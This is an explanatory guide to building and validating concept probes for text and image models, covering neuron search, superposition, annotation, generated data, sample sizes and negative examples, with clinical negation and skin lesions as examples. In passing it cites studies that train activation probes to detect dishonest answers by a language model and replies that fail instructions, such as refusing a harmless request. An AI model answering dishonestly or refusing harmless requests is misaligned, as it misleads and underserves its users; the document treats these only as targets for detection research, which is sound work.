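# Custom Concept Probes: Building and Validating Them for Text and Vision Models

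## What a custom concept probe is and what it can show

A custom concept probe is a set of examples that a user puts together to find out which parts of a trained neural network respond to a chosen concept. A concept here is any property that a person can judge present or absent in an input. Some of the examples contain the concept and the others don't. The user runs them all through the network, records the outputs of its neurons (its smallest computing units), and looks for neurons whose output differs between the two groups.

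Researchers found neurons of this kind before they had systematic ways to search for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of neural network internals, describes how two groups inspected language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. With a custom probe, the user instead starts with a concept and then looks for a neuron that tracks it.

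A hospital might start with the negated finding, a disease or sign that a clinical note mentions only to rule it out, as in "no evidence of pneumonia." A model that registers "pneumonia" but misses the "no" would treat the patient as having the disease. A skin clinic might start with the pigment network, which *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) defines as connected lines of pigment that form a grid. An even grid normally indicates a harmless mole, while an uneven one can be a clue to melanoma, though many unusual but benign moles have uneven grids too. Of the 823 lesion images that Lucieri and colleagues took from a public collection, 551 show a pigment network.

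### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes on a new list. The numbers the neurons output are called activations. They change with every input, and a concept probe records them.

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Each layer has two parts. The attention block carries information between tokens, so that the numbers for "pneumonia" can come to reflect the "no" three words earlier. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately and computes

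W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the token's current list of numbers. The matrix W₁ expands that list into a much longer one, the function σ changes each entry on its own (in the original transformer it replaced negative entries with zero), and W₂ shrinks the result back to size. The entries just after σ are the MLP neurons. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 239,616 of them, by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Since each neuron produces one activation per token, a clinical note of 100 tokens would yield almost 24 million numbers.

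Convolutional networks, which are common in medical imaging, slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Researchers call that grid a channel and treat it as a single neuron. A channel that responded to pigment networks would have high numbers along the brown lines and low numbers over bare skin.

Where a probe reads in the network matters. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that one could scramble the coordinates of a list such as the residual stream, undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and end up with an identical model. There is therefore no particular reason for a single coordinate there to represent a concept. This scrambling would change the model inside the MLP block, because σ acts on each entry separately. That makes concepts more likely to line up with individual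 neurons, though this isn't guaranteed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb, and needed about a hundred times fewer units when they read the MLP neurons than when they read the block's final output.

A model's answer doesn't include these numbers, so someone who uses a commercial model through a website or programming interface cannot record them. A company or hospital that trained its own network can look inside it, but outsiders can build concept probes only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Lucieri and colleagues, for example, worked on a skin-lesion classifier that a Brazilian laboratory had made public. For closed models, Barez and colleagues describe a substitute in which a language model summarises the differences between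 many pairs of answers from two systems, which can reveal how their behaviour differs but cannot locate a neuron.

### Why ready-made concept lists fall short

Tools that label neurons automatically usually come with a list of concepts. The best-known list for images is Broden, which researchers assembled for *Network Dissection* (2017), an early method for matching neurons to labelled parts of pictures. Broden has 1,197 classes, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). They cover colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes, and each corresponds to an ordinary English word rather than a specialist term like those dermatologists use to describe lesions.

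*Concept-Monitor* (2023) shows the effect of using the wrong vocabulary. It applied Broden labels to a network while the network learned to classify photographs of diabetic eye disease. As training went on, more neurons received labels for dots and patterns and fewer received labels for objects. This is plausible but nearly useless to an ophthalmologist, who wants to know which kind of lesion the dots are. *NeuronEye* (2026), a method that guides an image-and-text model with a vocabulary of neurons drawn from general pictures, appears to have the same gap. It lowered the model's accuracy on medical questions from 65.30% to 63.10%, and the researchers suspect that the vocabulary missed specialised medical concepts.

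Specialists have responded by writing their own concept lists. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) worked with two radiologists on a set of 763 concepts, about half of them specific to mammography. They also replaced the general model that normally matches pictures to words, because it had not been trained on mammography reports. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) took most of its labels for a skin-lesion classifier from the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use to spot melanoma.

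A ready-made list can also have wrong labels for the concepts it contains. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used a repackaged version of Broden, and its image model seemed unable to recognise certain concepts. Checking the pictures showed that the labels were at fault, so the paper dropped 27 concepts and kept 143.

Even when users write their own list of concepts, the examples determine what they can find. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) shows this with a network's "hockey arena" class. The explanation consisted of grandstand, goal, ice rink and skateboard with one set of labelled images, but plaything and road with another. Likewise, a user who tests neurons only for pigment network will describe whatever turns up in terms of pigment network.

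### The work in outline, and two meanings of "probe"

The user first writes a definition of the concept and collects positive and negative examples. The user then runs each example through the trained model, keeping its weights fixed, while a few lines of code copy the activations from the chosen layers. A scoring rule compares each neuron's activations on the two groups, most simply by subtracting the negative average from the positive average. The highest-scoring neurons are only candidates. The user checks them on held-out examples, compares their scores with what chance would produce, and finally alters their activations to see whether the model's output changes. NEO's *NeuroLens*, a software vendor's project page, describes a similar pipeline for several older models, with the last step optional. Its built-in concepts include negation, which it associates with neurons that respond to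 "not," "never" and "didn't." Negation in this sense is different from a negated finding. "The patient did not attend" contains "not" but rules out no disease, and "denies chest pain" rules out a symptom without using any of the three words.

The word "probe" has two meanings. On NEO's page, a probe is the set of examples, and Salahuddin and colleagues similarly speak of a "probing dataset." In most of the literature, however, a probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes the usual way to train a linear probe. Each example produces a list of activations, z, in one layer. Training adjusts a list of weights, v, and a number, b, to make z · v + b above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones. The direction v is called the concept activation vector, or CAV.

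"Probe" can mean either a set of data or a model fitted to data. The unambiguous terms are "concept dataset" for the examples and "linear probe" for the classifier. A custom concept probe is a concept dataset together with a rule for scoring neurons or directions on it. The rule can use a linear probe but doesn't have to.

### Decodable, selective, used

Suppose a search for negated findings identifies a promising neuron in the middle of a language model. Saying that the model "has a negation neuron" would combine three claims that need increasingly strong evidence.

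The most modest claim is that the concept is decodable from the layer, meaning that the activations there together carry enough information to tell a negated finding from an affirmed one. A linear probe supports this claim if it succeeds on notes it has not seen and does clearly better than the same kind of probe trained on arbitrary labels. Its success doesn't show that any particular neuron encodes the concept, since the probe can draw on all of them at once. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the example of a probe that predicts the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model is very unlikely to use that count.

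A more specific claim is that one neuron is selective, meaning it responds more to inputs with the concept than to inputs without it. The evidence has to come from that neuron's own activations, and the negative examples have to be hard to distinguish from the positive ones. A neuron that separates "no evidence of pneumonia" from a recipe may respond to medical language in general. The neuron should also separate "no evidence of pneumonia" from "evidence of pneumonia," and keep doing so on examples that weren't used to choose it. With a couple of hundred thousand neurons to pick from, some will look selective on a small dataset by chance.

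Observation alone cannot establish the strongest claim, that the model uses the neuron. That requires an intervention, such as replacing the neuron's activation with zero, with its average, or with the value it takes on a sentence that affirms the finding. If the model then starts to treat the pneumonia as real and its other answers stay the same, that is good evidence that it uses the neuron.

Experiments have found a gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used three methods to rank the 768 neurons in several layers of multilingual BERT, an older model, by their relevance to grammatical properties such as number and tense. They then changed the top neurons to see which ones affected the model's predictions. The simplest method, a difference between averages, was the best at finding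 neurons that affected predictions, but not at finding neurons from which a classifier could read the property. The two sets of neurons overlapped but were not the same. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for directions in a medical language model. Researchers could read types of failure from the model's activations, but pushing the activations along the corresponding directions did not reliably change its behaviour.

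These claims are not strictly ordered, however. An intervention can succeed where a linear probe fails if the model stores the concept in a form the probe cannot read. A neuron can also matter even though ablating it changes nothing because, as Barez and colleagues note, other parts of the network may carry the same information. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale with six levels, from mere presence in the activations to an explanation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to, and they also warn against assuming that one level implies another.

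### When a concept has no neuron of its own

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one thing, which complicates all of this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

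A dataset can only reveal a neuron's responses to concepts that appear in it, which can mislead anyone building a concept probe. If the positives are wild boars and the negatives are other animals, a neuron that responds to both boars and lipstick will look like an excellent boar detector.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features occurred often, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

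A smaller arrangement from Shi and colleagues, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, shows what overlap does. As an illustration with invented values, let a layer have two neurons and three concepts to store:

| What the photograph contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network only | 1 | 0 |
| Hair only | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Ruler marks only | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Pigment network and hair | 0.5 | 0.87 |
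| All three | 0 | 0 |

Hair and ruler marks each affect both neurons here. Neuron 1 rises for a pigment network, but only half as much if the picture also contains hair. When all three concepts are present, their effects cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as for a photograph that contains none of them. Such collisions do little harm if the concepts seldom occur together.

Overlap can also make a linear readout inaccurate. Shi and colleagues describe a single neuron that stores two independent concepts, going to +1 for one and −1 for the other. If each concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a readout that ignores negative values recovers the first concept almost perfectly, failing only on the 1 in 10,000 inputs that contain both. The best linear estimate accounts for only half of that concept's variance. A poor score from a linear method is therefore weak evidence that a concept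 is absent.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two concepts can have directions at right angles and still each involve the same two neurons, if those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Other neurons may only appear polysemantic. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both finance and geography may just be responding to the word, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of the neurons shared between two senses of a word were doing this.

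Individual neurons can still be useful for describing what a model does. Using a better method of ranking them, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama's preference for the correct verb form when the other MLP neurons were held at their average values. That made neurons as compact a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate overlapping concepts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But verb agreement is fairly simple grammar, and it still took about 200 neurons. A model could handle negated findings very well without having any single neuron that could be called a "negated finding" neuron.

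## Defining the concept and collecting positive examples

The first step in building a concept probe is to write a definition of the concept precise enough that two people labelling the same example will usually agree. Because the network receives only the examples and not the definition, the labelled examples determine what the concept means in practice. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) makes this point about image models.

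### Writing the definition

A definition of "negated finding" might read: the writer names a disease, symptom or sign and states that this patient does not currently have it. A positive example has to meet every part of this. The user then needs rulings on the difficult cases, such as these illustrative ones:

| Phrase in the note | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of pneumonia" | Positive | Names a finding and rules it out |
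| "The film rules out pneumonia" | Positive | Same meaning without the word "no" |
| "Afebrile" | Positive | Means "without fever" |
| "CT ordered to rule out pneumonia" | Negative | The question is still open |
| "Cannot exclude pneumonia" | Negative | The finding remains possible |
| "No family history of melanoma" | Negative | Concerns relatives, not the patient |
| "The rash disappeared" | Borderline | Absent now, but the patient had it |
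| "Lungs unremarkable" | Borderline | Names no particular finding |

Someone with a different purpose might reverse some of these choices. The annotation guidelines in *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?*, for example, treat both a rash that disappeared and unremarkable abdominal findings as absent conditions.

Such choices also differ between well-known datasets. *Negation’s Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) compared four collections of clinical text in which people had marked negated terms. Only i2b2 counted "afebrile" as negated, because the other three required a separate negating word. Terms with a built-in negation, such as "NAD" for "no acute distress," made up 8.3% of the negated terms in one part of i2b2. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026), "NAD" stands for "nothing abnormal discovered," which would be borderline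 under the definition above because it names no finding.

Wu and colleagues trained negation-detection software on each collection and tested it on the others. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of negated terms found with the share of detections that were correct, and has a maximum of 100. On one test collection, software trained on i2b2 scored 95.4 and software trained on another collection scored 59.3. The differences in annotation rules that they examined did not fully explain such gaps. More recent models do well within a single health service. Guellil and colleagues report an F1 of 88.8 for a clinical version of BERT that labelled whole discharge summaries for 12 syndromes of old age and whether each was negated. They trained and tested it on summaries from the same region of Scotland, so the result doesn't show that the model would do as well at hospitals elsewhere.

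Positive examples without the word "no" are easy to miss, so the user has to look for them deliberately. In Wu and colleagues' combined data, a "no" among the five preceding words was one of the two strongest clues to negation. A random sample of negated findings will therefore contain mostly "no" phrases, and a search based on it may find only neurons that respond to that word. Some positive examples contain no negating word at all. For instance, Guellil and colleagues' annotators marked weight loss as negated when a daughter reported that her father had a good appetite and had kept his weight up.

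A good definition usually takes several rounds. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They drafted a definition for each and asked a language model to write examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher then labelled the examples alone, using both the draft and intuition. When they compared labels, they found features they had been using that the draft didn't mention, and they settled on a final version after two or three rounds. Their final definition of ambition was a character's desire to reach a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage.

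Borrowed guidelines can contain rules that don't suit a concept probe. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* improved its guideline by adding example phrases that had caused disagreement. It also counted any finding that a report didn't mention as absent. That rule makes sense for filling in a table about patients, but it would ruin a "negated finding" dataset, because almost every sentence omits pneumonia and would be wrongly labeled as negating it.

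### Choosing what to label

The definition must also state whether the label applies to a token, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. "No fever but a productive cough" contains one negated finding and one affirmed finding. The whole sentence is a positive example of negation, but if phrases are labeled separately, "fever" is positive and "cough" is negative. These two phrases make a useful comparison because they come from the same patient and writer. Whole notes are a poor unit for this concept because nearly all of them rule something out, which would leave few negatives.

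Annotators agree more easily on larger units. Guellil and colleagues had two clinicians mark phrases independently and gave a document a label if it contained at least one matching phrase. When they counted syndromes together with negation, agreement between the clinicians (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.820 for phrases and 0.924 for documents.

In most current language models, the activations at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The activations at "pneumonia" can therefore reflect the negation in "the film rules out pneumonia," but not in "pneumonia was ruled out," where the negation comes later. A user who labels individual tokens has to separate these cases or read the activations at the end of the sentence.

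For photographs, an example can be the whole image or a region of it. The definition should also require the concept to be visible. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues applied this rule when they relabelled part of a popular collection of bird photographs. If a species has a yellow belly but the photograph doesn't show it, "yellow belly" counts as absent. Likewise, a skin lesion's pigment network should not count if glare hides it, even if a dermatologist knows it is there.

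### Measuring agreement

The usual test of a definition is to have at least two people apply it independently. Raw agreement can be misleading when the concept is rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of examples on which the two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. As an illustration, suppose two annotators read 100 sentences, each marks 10 as negated findings, and only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 sentences, counting the 85 that neither marked. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. By the scale in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, values below 0.4 are poor and values from 0.75 are excellent.

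In Abdelwahab and colleagues' study, agreement among four annotators was 0.75 for both ambition and envy, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The researchers then removed examples with only a weak majority, which left 360 of 397 for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy.

A trial run can improve agreement. Guellil and colleagues' two clinicians annotated 50 discharge summaries, discussed every disagreement and clarified the guidelines. On 409 new summaries, their agreement on phrases rose from 0.630 to 0.721. This measure also required details such as "suspected" or "history of" to match. The clearer rules are a likely cause, although the new summaries may have been easier. Under one of these rules, annotators mark a condition as suspected if the doctor who wrote the note was unsure, and use the label "low confidence" if they are unsure what the note means. A "negated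 finding" dataset needs the same distinction, because "pneumonia seems unlikely" expresses the writer's doubt even though its meaning is clear to the annotator.

Skin features are harder to label consistently. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared six people's judgements of photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier) with those of a colleague, a dermatologist with more than 20 years of experience. On atypical pigment network, four of the six had a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 with the dermatologist, and the other two were lower. Medical students also had low initial agreement on this feature in *Issues in Melanoma Detection*, which attributes this to a vague definition. The word "atypical" may be part of the difficulty. Someone building a probe could ask only whether a network is present, which seems easier to judge, and test atypical networks separately.

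How disputed examples are labeled also matters. In *Comparative Dermoscopic Analysis of Melanoma In Situ Versus Thin Invasive Melanoma*, a feature counted as present only if both dermatologists saw it. This rule keeps the positives clean but puts every disputed image among the negatives. For a concept probe, it is safer to leave disputed examples out of both the positives and the negatives and keep them as a separate set, to see later how a candidate neuron responds to them.

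### Where positive examples come from

Existing annotated data is the quickest source of positive examples. The i2b2 collection, for example, contains 6,144 negated medical problems and is available to researchers who sign a data use agreement. Users can also draw on the data that trained the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues studied networks that classified images of traffic signs and computer-drawn trains. They varied the share of the networks' training images in their probes' training data and found no significant effect on accuracy.

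Labels in existing data may be wrong, or right for a different definition. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked 11 attributes in the bird collection, 18.2% of the labels were wrong, and 93.4% of the errors marked an attribute as present when it wasn't. Training probes on these labels lowered accuracy by 13.1% in relative terms. Flipping 20% of labels at random, across all their image collections, lowered accuracy by only 9.3%. Errors concentrated among the positives appear to do more damage, so those are the labels to check first.

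Expert labelling costs more, but the user controls the definition and can apply it to the text or images the model will handle. Wu and colleagues found that annotating examples from the target collection was the most reliable way to improve negation detection. Much of the expense comes from finding examples. Only 3,215 of the 64,336 sentences in Guellil and colleagues' summaries mentioned any of the 12 syndromes. A keyword search can speed this up, but it finds only the wordings that somebody thought to search for.

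Text written by a language model costs little to produce and is easy to control. The user can request 50 negated findings that don't use the word "no," or the same sentence with the finding affirmed. Generated text also avoids exposing patient records; Guellil and colleagues note that hospitals often cannot send notes to an outside company's model. But it can miss features of real text. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations and measured their AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, probes trained on real conversations reached 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated conversations levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, even as more of the same kind were added.

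In image datasets, cropping a photograph to the pigment network can remove rulers and other distractions, but it also makes the lesion fill more of the frame. If only the positives are cropped, a neuron that responds to magnification will look like a pigment-network detector. An expert can also outline the network (segmentation), which lets researchers compare a channel's activations inside and outside the outline in the same photograph, with the same camera and patient. Outlining takes more expert time per image than a yes-or-no label.

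Generated images can come with exact labels. For example, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used drawings of trains that a program produced by fixed rules, where a passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle in it. The networks they tested had learned from the same kind of drawings, but a skin classifier trained on photographs might react to artificial textures in a generated lesion. A user should therefore confirm any result from generated images on real ones.

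### A pipeline for generated text

To generate text examples, Abdelwahab and colleagues cut English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into passages of one to three sentences. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove passages that were incoherent or not mainly about people. The remaining 30,000 passages served as templates for sentence structure. The researchers collected them without any concept in mind, so the templates can be reused for other concepts.

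Next, they gave the concept's definition to two instances of GPT-4o. One wrote examples with the concept and the other wrote examples without it, and both kept the word order of the same template but changed its meaning. The setting, such as the workplace, sport, politics or music, changed every five examples. In one template, Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. From this, the first instance had Jake announce, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and the second had Sarah post, "I need the followers to see this."

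The generator didn't always follow its instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4o label every example again with a different prompt. They revised this prompt until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time, on at least 360 examples per concept. They kept a pair only if its two examples received opposite labels and neither contained an obvious word such as "ambitious" or "aspire."

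The last filter removes many labelling errors. If the generator always follows instructions and the classifier independently mislabels 8% of examples, both labels will be right in 85% of pairs and both wrong in 0.6%. Keeping only pairs with opposite labels discards the other 15% or so, and fewer than 1% of the remaining pairs have their labels swapped. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model wrote and labelled the examples and may misunderstand the concept in the same way both times.

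The researchers trained linear probes on 70% of each dataset and tested them on 20%. These are the results for layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, reading the activations at the last token:

| Concept | Examples | Human labels used to check the classifier | Classifier accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% | 91% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% | 90% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% | 96% |
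| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% | 95% |

The probe accuracies are limited evidence that the probes detect the intended concepts. For democracy, the probe matched the classifier's labels 96% of the time, but the classifier matched the human labels only 92% of the time. The probe may have learned GPT-4o's version of democracy, including its mistakes. The training and test examples also came from the same generator, so the test doesn't measure how well the probe works on text from other sources.

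Vocabulary may also account for much of the probe's success. When the researchers averaged the model's initial vectors for each word, before any layer had combined words, a probe still detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The two groups of examples therefore differed considerably in vocabulary, despite their matching structure. However, the probe on these averages failed to track ambition through longer stories, while probes that read the contextual activations at each word followed it fairly well.

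Adapting this pipeline to negated findings would require at least two changes. The templates should come from clinical notes rather than old novels. The negatives should include the concept's opposite, which the researchers told the generator to avoid along with the concept itself. For "negated finding," that instruction would exclude "evidence of pneumonia," the hard negative the dataset should include.

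### How many examples a linear probe needs

A few hundred examples are often enough for a linear probe. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested five types of probe, two of them linear, on eight image networks, for concepts such as "furry," "striped" and "yellow belly." Half the examples in each dataset were positive and half were negative. For concepts relevant to the network's task, accuracy began to level off at around 200 training examples. With 250, it averaged 97.3% of the highest value they measured. Irrelevant concepts needed more examples and still gave worse results, probably because the network could do its task without keeping that information. For a melanoma classifier, pigment network should be a relevant concept and the colour of the examination room an irrelevant one.

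Checkervarty found that the number depends heavily on the concept. The study used between 10 and 590 generated conversations to train probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. One probe detected high-stakes situations, another detected replies that could harm a person, and a third detected whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Four different language models wrote the training data. These are the results with data from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when the prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test:

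| What the probe detects | AUROC with 80 examples | AUROC with 590 examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Harmful reply | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.724 | 0.932 |

To compare concepts, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the scores,

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k sets its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its possible gain. The median value of m was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

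The reason was mostly coverage, because a reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied or repeating an earlier answer. Within a single kind of conversation, a probe for any of the concepts made half its gain with only about 7 to 11 generated examples. But for instruction following, examples of one kind helped much less with other kinds. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the others scored 0.80, compared with 0.98 for the high-stakes concept.

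This suggests a practical test. The user lists the K kinds of example that the concept covers, trains a probe on each kind alone and measures its average AUROC on the others, T. The mixed dataset then needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and so is R. If a probe trained on one kind can only guess on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. As an illustration, suppose negated findings come in five kinds ("no X," "denies X," "X ruled out," single words like "afebrile," and inferences from normal results) and T is 0.80. R is then 2.6, and a need of 10 examples per kind becomes 26 for the mixture. That would bring only half the possible gain, so the full dataset would have to be several times larger. The formula is also rough. It came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real examples,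 and for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

Some concepts are so rare that even 26 examples are hard to find. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used 1 to 10 positives to train probes that recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives, adding many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

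Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write additional spam. For the five best probes, doubling the positives with generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the results worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for today's models. They also removed emails that Gemma misjudged when asked directly, leaving only those it could already classify.

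### Why a search for single neurons is different

These numbers are all for probes that combine many activations, so they don't show how many examples it takes to find one neuron. To see how much combining helps, suppose a layer has 400 neurons whose average activations on positives and negatives differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, with independent, bell-shaped noise. Each neuron alone has an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Their sum separates the groups by 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.998.

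Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced their ambition probe at layer 15 from 4,096 weights to 40, and accuracy fell only from 91% to 78%. But each of the 40 inputs was a mixture of all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so shrinking the probe did not turn it into a search for individual neurons.

Small samples affect the two methods differently as well. The uncertainty in one neuron's difference between averages, in standard deviations, is about

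√(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 10 of each, this is 0.45, so a neuron with a true difference of 0.5 could easily appear to have none, or twice as much. Raising the negatives to 1,750 only lowers the uncertainty to 0.32, because the 10 positives still limit it. With 250 of each, it is 0.09. A linear probe can tolerate errors in its individual weights because they partly cancel when it adds up thousands of activations. A neuron search ranks the noisy values themselves, so luck has more influence on the result.

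A few dozen examples may reveal a neuron that responds very strongly to negated findings, but nobody can know in advance whether the network has one, so it is safer to collect at least the few hundred examples that suffice for a linear probe. A user might start with 50 positives of each of the five kinds of negated finding, rank the neurons separately on two random halves of the data, and collect more examples if the two halves share few top-ranked neurons.

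## Choosing negative examples and splitting the data

A neuron's score depends on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones, because it measures a difference between the two groups. If the negatives are recipes, a neuron that responds to medical language in general can be mistaken for one that detects negated findings. That neuron will do no better than chance if the negatives are affirmed findings from the same notes, but a neuron that responds to the word "no" will score very well. The same is true of directions. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes a CAV as relative, because it points from the negative concept to the positive one and changes if either is replaced.

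*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* labelled the neurons of one image network twice, using a different collection of labelled pictures each time. Of 123 neurons with strong responses, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so polysemantic neurons explain little of the difference. The two collections differed in their positives as well as their negatives, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, but it shows how much a label can depend on which pictures are compared.

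### Random, hard and matched negatives

There are three common ways to choose negatives. These are illustrative examples of each:

| Kind of negative | For "No evidence of pneumonia" | For a photograph with a pigment network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the same source | "Lives with her daughter" | Any lesion without a network |
| Hard negative | "Cannot exclude pneumonia" | A lesion without a network, crossed by hairs |
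| Matched pair | "Evidence of pneumonia" | The same photograph with the network edited out |

Random negatives are the traditional choice. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that defined CAVs, suggests comparing photographs of striped objects with random photographs. Random negatives are easy to collect, and if they come from the text or images the model normally handles, they show how a neuron will behave in ordinary use. They can also reveal responses that nobody thought to test for. For example, a set of hand-picked animals would never show that a neuron responds to lipstick as well as wild boars, but a large random sample might.

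The negatives should come from the same source as the positives, or the probe may detect the source instead of the concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), linear probes on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, perfectly separated three types of reasoning, but the tasks also differed in format, and format alone was enough for a perfect score. In work on melanoma, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) drew its random images from the same pool as its positives, while *Explaining Explainability* (2024) switched to images that experts had labelled "absent" after random ones gave CAVs with accuracies of only 50–65%.

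The main weakness of random negatives is that most are too easy. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to golden retrievers. If the negatives are animals other than dogs, "golden retriever" and "Pembroke corgi" will both look like good descriptions, because the neuron responds to none of the negatives. To tell the two descriptions apart, the negatives must include pictures of other dog breeds.

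Hoang and colleagues test whether a neuron responds more strongly to a proposed concept than to its siblings, which are other members of the same broader category. A language model names the category and five siblings. For each sibling, it writes two pairs of captions, with the concept in one caption of each pair and the sibling in the other. An image generator makes five pictures from each caption, giving 50 positives and 50 negatives. The score is the share of the 2,500 positive-negative combinations in which the positive picture activates the neuron more strongly. One neuron in an image model scored 0.984 for "NFL team merchandise." The negatives included merchandise from other sports, such as tennis.

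Hard negatives take more work to check because they are close to the concept. Hoang and colleagues' language model sometimes chose too broad a category, such as "cars" for "red sedans" instead of "sedans of a particular color." It also offered "rectangles" as a sibling of "lines," although every picture of a rectangle contains lines. *Ontology Completion with Natural Language Inference and Concept Embeddings* (2024) had the same problem with logical rules. It tried to make false rules by replacing a concept with one of its five nearest neighbours in meaning, but some of the resulting rules were true. Two trained annotators therefore checked every rule, and the paper kept only those that both judged false.

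Simple rules can produce many hard negatives for text. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) replaces a key word in a definition with its opposite, or swaps in the definition of a different type of thing, such as a place instead of a person. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, has a language model insert a given word into a passage so that it conveys one concept without mentioning a contrasting concept. A similar prompt could put "negative" into a clinical sentence in the sense of "a negative attitude" rather than "a negative test."

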